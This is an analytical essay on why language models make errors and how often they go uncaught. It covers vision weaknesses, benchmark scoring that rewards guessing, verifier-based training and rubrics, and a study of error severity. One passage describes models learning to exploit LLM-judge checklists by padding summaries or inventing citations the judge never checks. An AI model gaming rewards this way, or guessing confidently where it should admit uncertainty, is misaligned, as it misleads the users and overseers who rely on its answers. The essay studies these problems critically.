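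The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions. Images accompanied 58% of them, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. An LLM also assigned the causes of the errors, although a second LLM put the share at 72%. The models also scored lower on questions with images. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each to pass, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text questions but only 64% to 89% of those with images.

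Vision is a weak point in other tests too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual tasks, the best result of six models, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in each of three attempts, though that was before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra.

Anyone who looks at the picture can usually catch these errors. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people took a median of one minute to answer a visual question. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models, while the reverse was true of logical deduction. Checkers are most useful when they don't make the same mistakes as the model, so people are well placed to catch errors about images. They don't have this advantage with a 10,000-token transcript they haven't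 read.

Asking the same question again would expose only some of the errors. About half of the models' shortfall on the strict test came from questions they got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions they sometimes got right. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. A chatbot could make much the same mistake when giving advice, for example by giving Reyes the usual advice for a sprain despite his allergy.

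*Humanity's First Exam* has no question types that involve summarising or giving advice, so it can't show how error rates in those tasks compare with others. But together with FACTS, it makes it hard to argue that models are unusually error-prone when they summarise. There is a much stronger case that errors in these tasks are caught less often.

### Rewards for guessing

One explanation for why models make confident errors is how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present this explanation in two parts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They prove that a model can learn to produce errors at this stage even if the text contains none.

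Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above a set threshold. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, then

rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

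where *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after pretraining.

For example, a stranger's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. A model that has never seen the date can't work it out from the rest of the text, so it will do no better than chance on the test and get about half its answers wrong. The formula then puts its error rate when writing such birthdays close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns.

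A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". According to the second part of the argument, later training doesn't teach it to because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three right and scores 73, but it also makes 27 false statements. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guessed would score 46.

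In FACTS, for example, ranking by accuracy on the questions answered from memory puts o3 slightly above GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), even though o3 gave about a third more wrong answers. GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and o3 about 41.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has since included AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, among the nine tests in the index described on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement on the index to fewer hallucinations. But FACTS, which came out three months after Kalai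 and colleagues' paper, still uses plain accuracy as its main score.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because models that are scored on the same benchmarks behave very differently. On the memory questions in FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 67.6%. GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers than most other models, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. A developer can evidently train a model to decline more often, though this makes it somewhat less useful.

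The argument also fits some errors better than others. A model that summarises a document doesn't need to guess, because the facts are in the text. Guessing might explain why GPT-4 invented return warnings when the emergency notes had none, but it doesn't explain why a model leaves out an allergy that the notes mention. Penalising wrong claims could even make omissions more common, because a model could avoid penalties by writing less.

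In advice, the equivalent of "I don't know" is often a question, such as "Do you have any allergies?" A benchmark that scores only a model's first reply gives the model no credit for asking, and may penalise it for not yet recommending anything. The pressure to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe could therefore be at least as strong for advice as for trivia, although their paper doesn't test this.

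### Training on work that a computer can check

Training might also widen the gap between tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. For maths and code, a program can assign the reward by comparing the answer with a key or running tests, and these automatic checks can be repeated on a huge scale. Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

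If that is right, models improve fastest at the tasks where people already catch most of the errors. In the example at the start of this section, halving the errors in the code would reduce the rate of uncaught errors from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the rate for summaries stayed the same, it would go from 3.6 times the rate for code to 7.2 times.

People who expect models to keep up on open-ended tasks point to rubrics, because an LLM judge can mark an answer against a checklist and a developer can use that mark as the reward. After training on thousands of checklists that give extra weight to facts like Reyes's ibuprofen allergy, a model should get better at including allergies, even when it summarises notes that nobody has written a checklist for. Jeong's study of biomedical questions found that judges agree with each other much more when they have a checklist, so the reward should be fairly consistent.

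Training can also teach a model to exploit whatever the checklist misses. If the checklist rewards only what a summary includes, the model can score higher by writing longer summaries. If the judge never opens the sources, an invented citation may score as high as a real one. Developers could add criteria for length and check the citations separately, but each addition takes more resources or makes the reward less reliable.

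Results from released models are mixed on whether easily checked tasks improve faster. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, scores on FACTS rose by 20 percentage points for search and 13 for memory, both of which use short answers that are easy to mark, while the score for long answers based on a document fell by five points. But from o3 to GPT-5, the document score rose by 33 points, while search rose by only three and memory fell slightly.

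Other evidence is just as mixed. GPT-5 left out far fewer key facts than GPT-4o when it summarised conversations. But in the citation tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors at citing pages that supported their claims.

Newer models are better at open-ended work. On Surge AI's legal tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 41.4%. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 126 Elo points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which came out about a month earlier. A lead of that size means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Its presentation score was 293 points higher and its analytical quality score 120 points higher. Better presentation doesn't make a report more accurate, and it may make the remaining errors harder to spot.

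Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for models. A program can check a count of the mugs in a picture against an answer key, yet vision questions like this were among the hardest for models. Extra reasoning helped little. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict test fell by 42 points for maths and rule-following tasks but only three for vision. Models can still improve quickly at vision, as the strict score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

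None of these comparisons can settle the argument, because successive models differ in size, data and many other respects besides the rewards used in training. A proper test would train copies of one model with different rewards and count the errors in their summaries and advice.

### Errors of different severity

Two models with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Wang (2026) tested this in *ERRORQUAKE* on 21 open-weight models. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology. LLM judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps.

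Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity *m* or more) = *a* − *b* × *m*.

The number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of 10^*b* with each extra point of severity, so a lower *b* means that a larger share of the errors are serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but *b* was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. If the formula held from severity 1 to 3, about 49 of every 1,000 DeepSeek errors rated 1 or higher would be rated 3 or higher, compared with about six for Ministral.

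Wang's main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*. This count, which uses human ratings, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the three human raters scored only about 35 answers per model from 15 of the models, which make only 105 pairs. The LLM judges' ratings give 31 pairs, and other ways of combining two judges' scores give from 7 to 58.

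The measure is also fragile. When Wang reduced the nine-step scale to five steps, the ranking of models by *b* changed almost completely. Larger models seemed to make a higher share of serious errors, but this relationship reversed when Wang changed the cut-off for which errors to include. Wang had also predicted that a model's errors on easy questions could be used to forecast how many serious errors it made on hard ones, but the forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models. Wang, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, reports these failures openly.

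The study makes a good case that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, but not for any particular ranking of models by severity. It doesn't cover the leading closed models or reasoning models, and its short factual questions are quite unlike summaries or advice.

Severity should also be considered alongside detection. Suppose two models each make 20 errors per 1,000 claims, but one of the first model's errors is serious, compared with five of the second's. If readers catch half of all errors, they miss ten from each model, including an average of 0.5 serious ones from the first and 2.5 from the second. But if the second model's serious errors are invented court cases, which a search of a legal database would expose, readers might catch 90% of them. They would then miss an average of 0.5, the same as for the first model.
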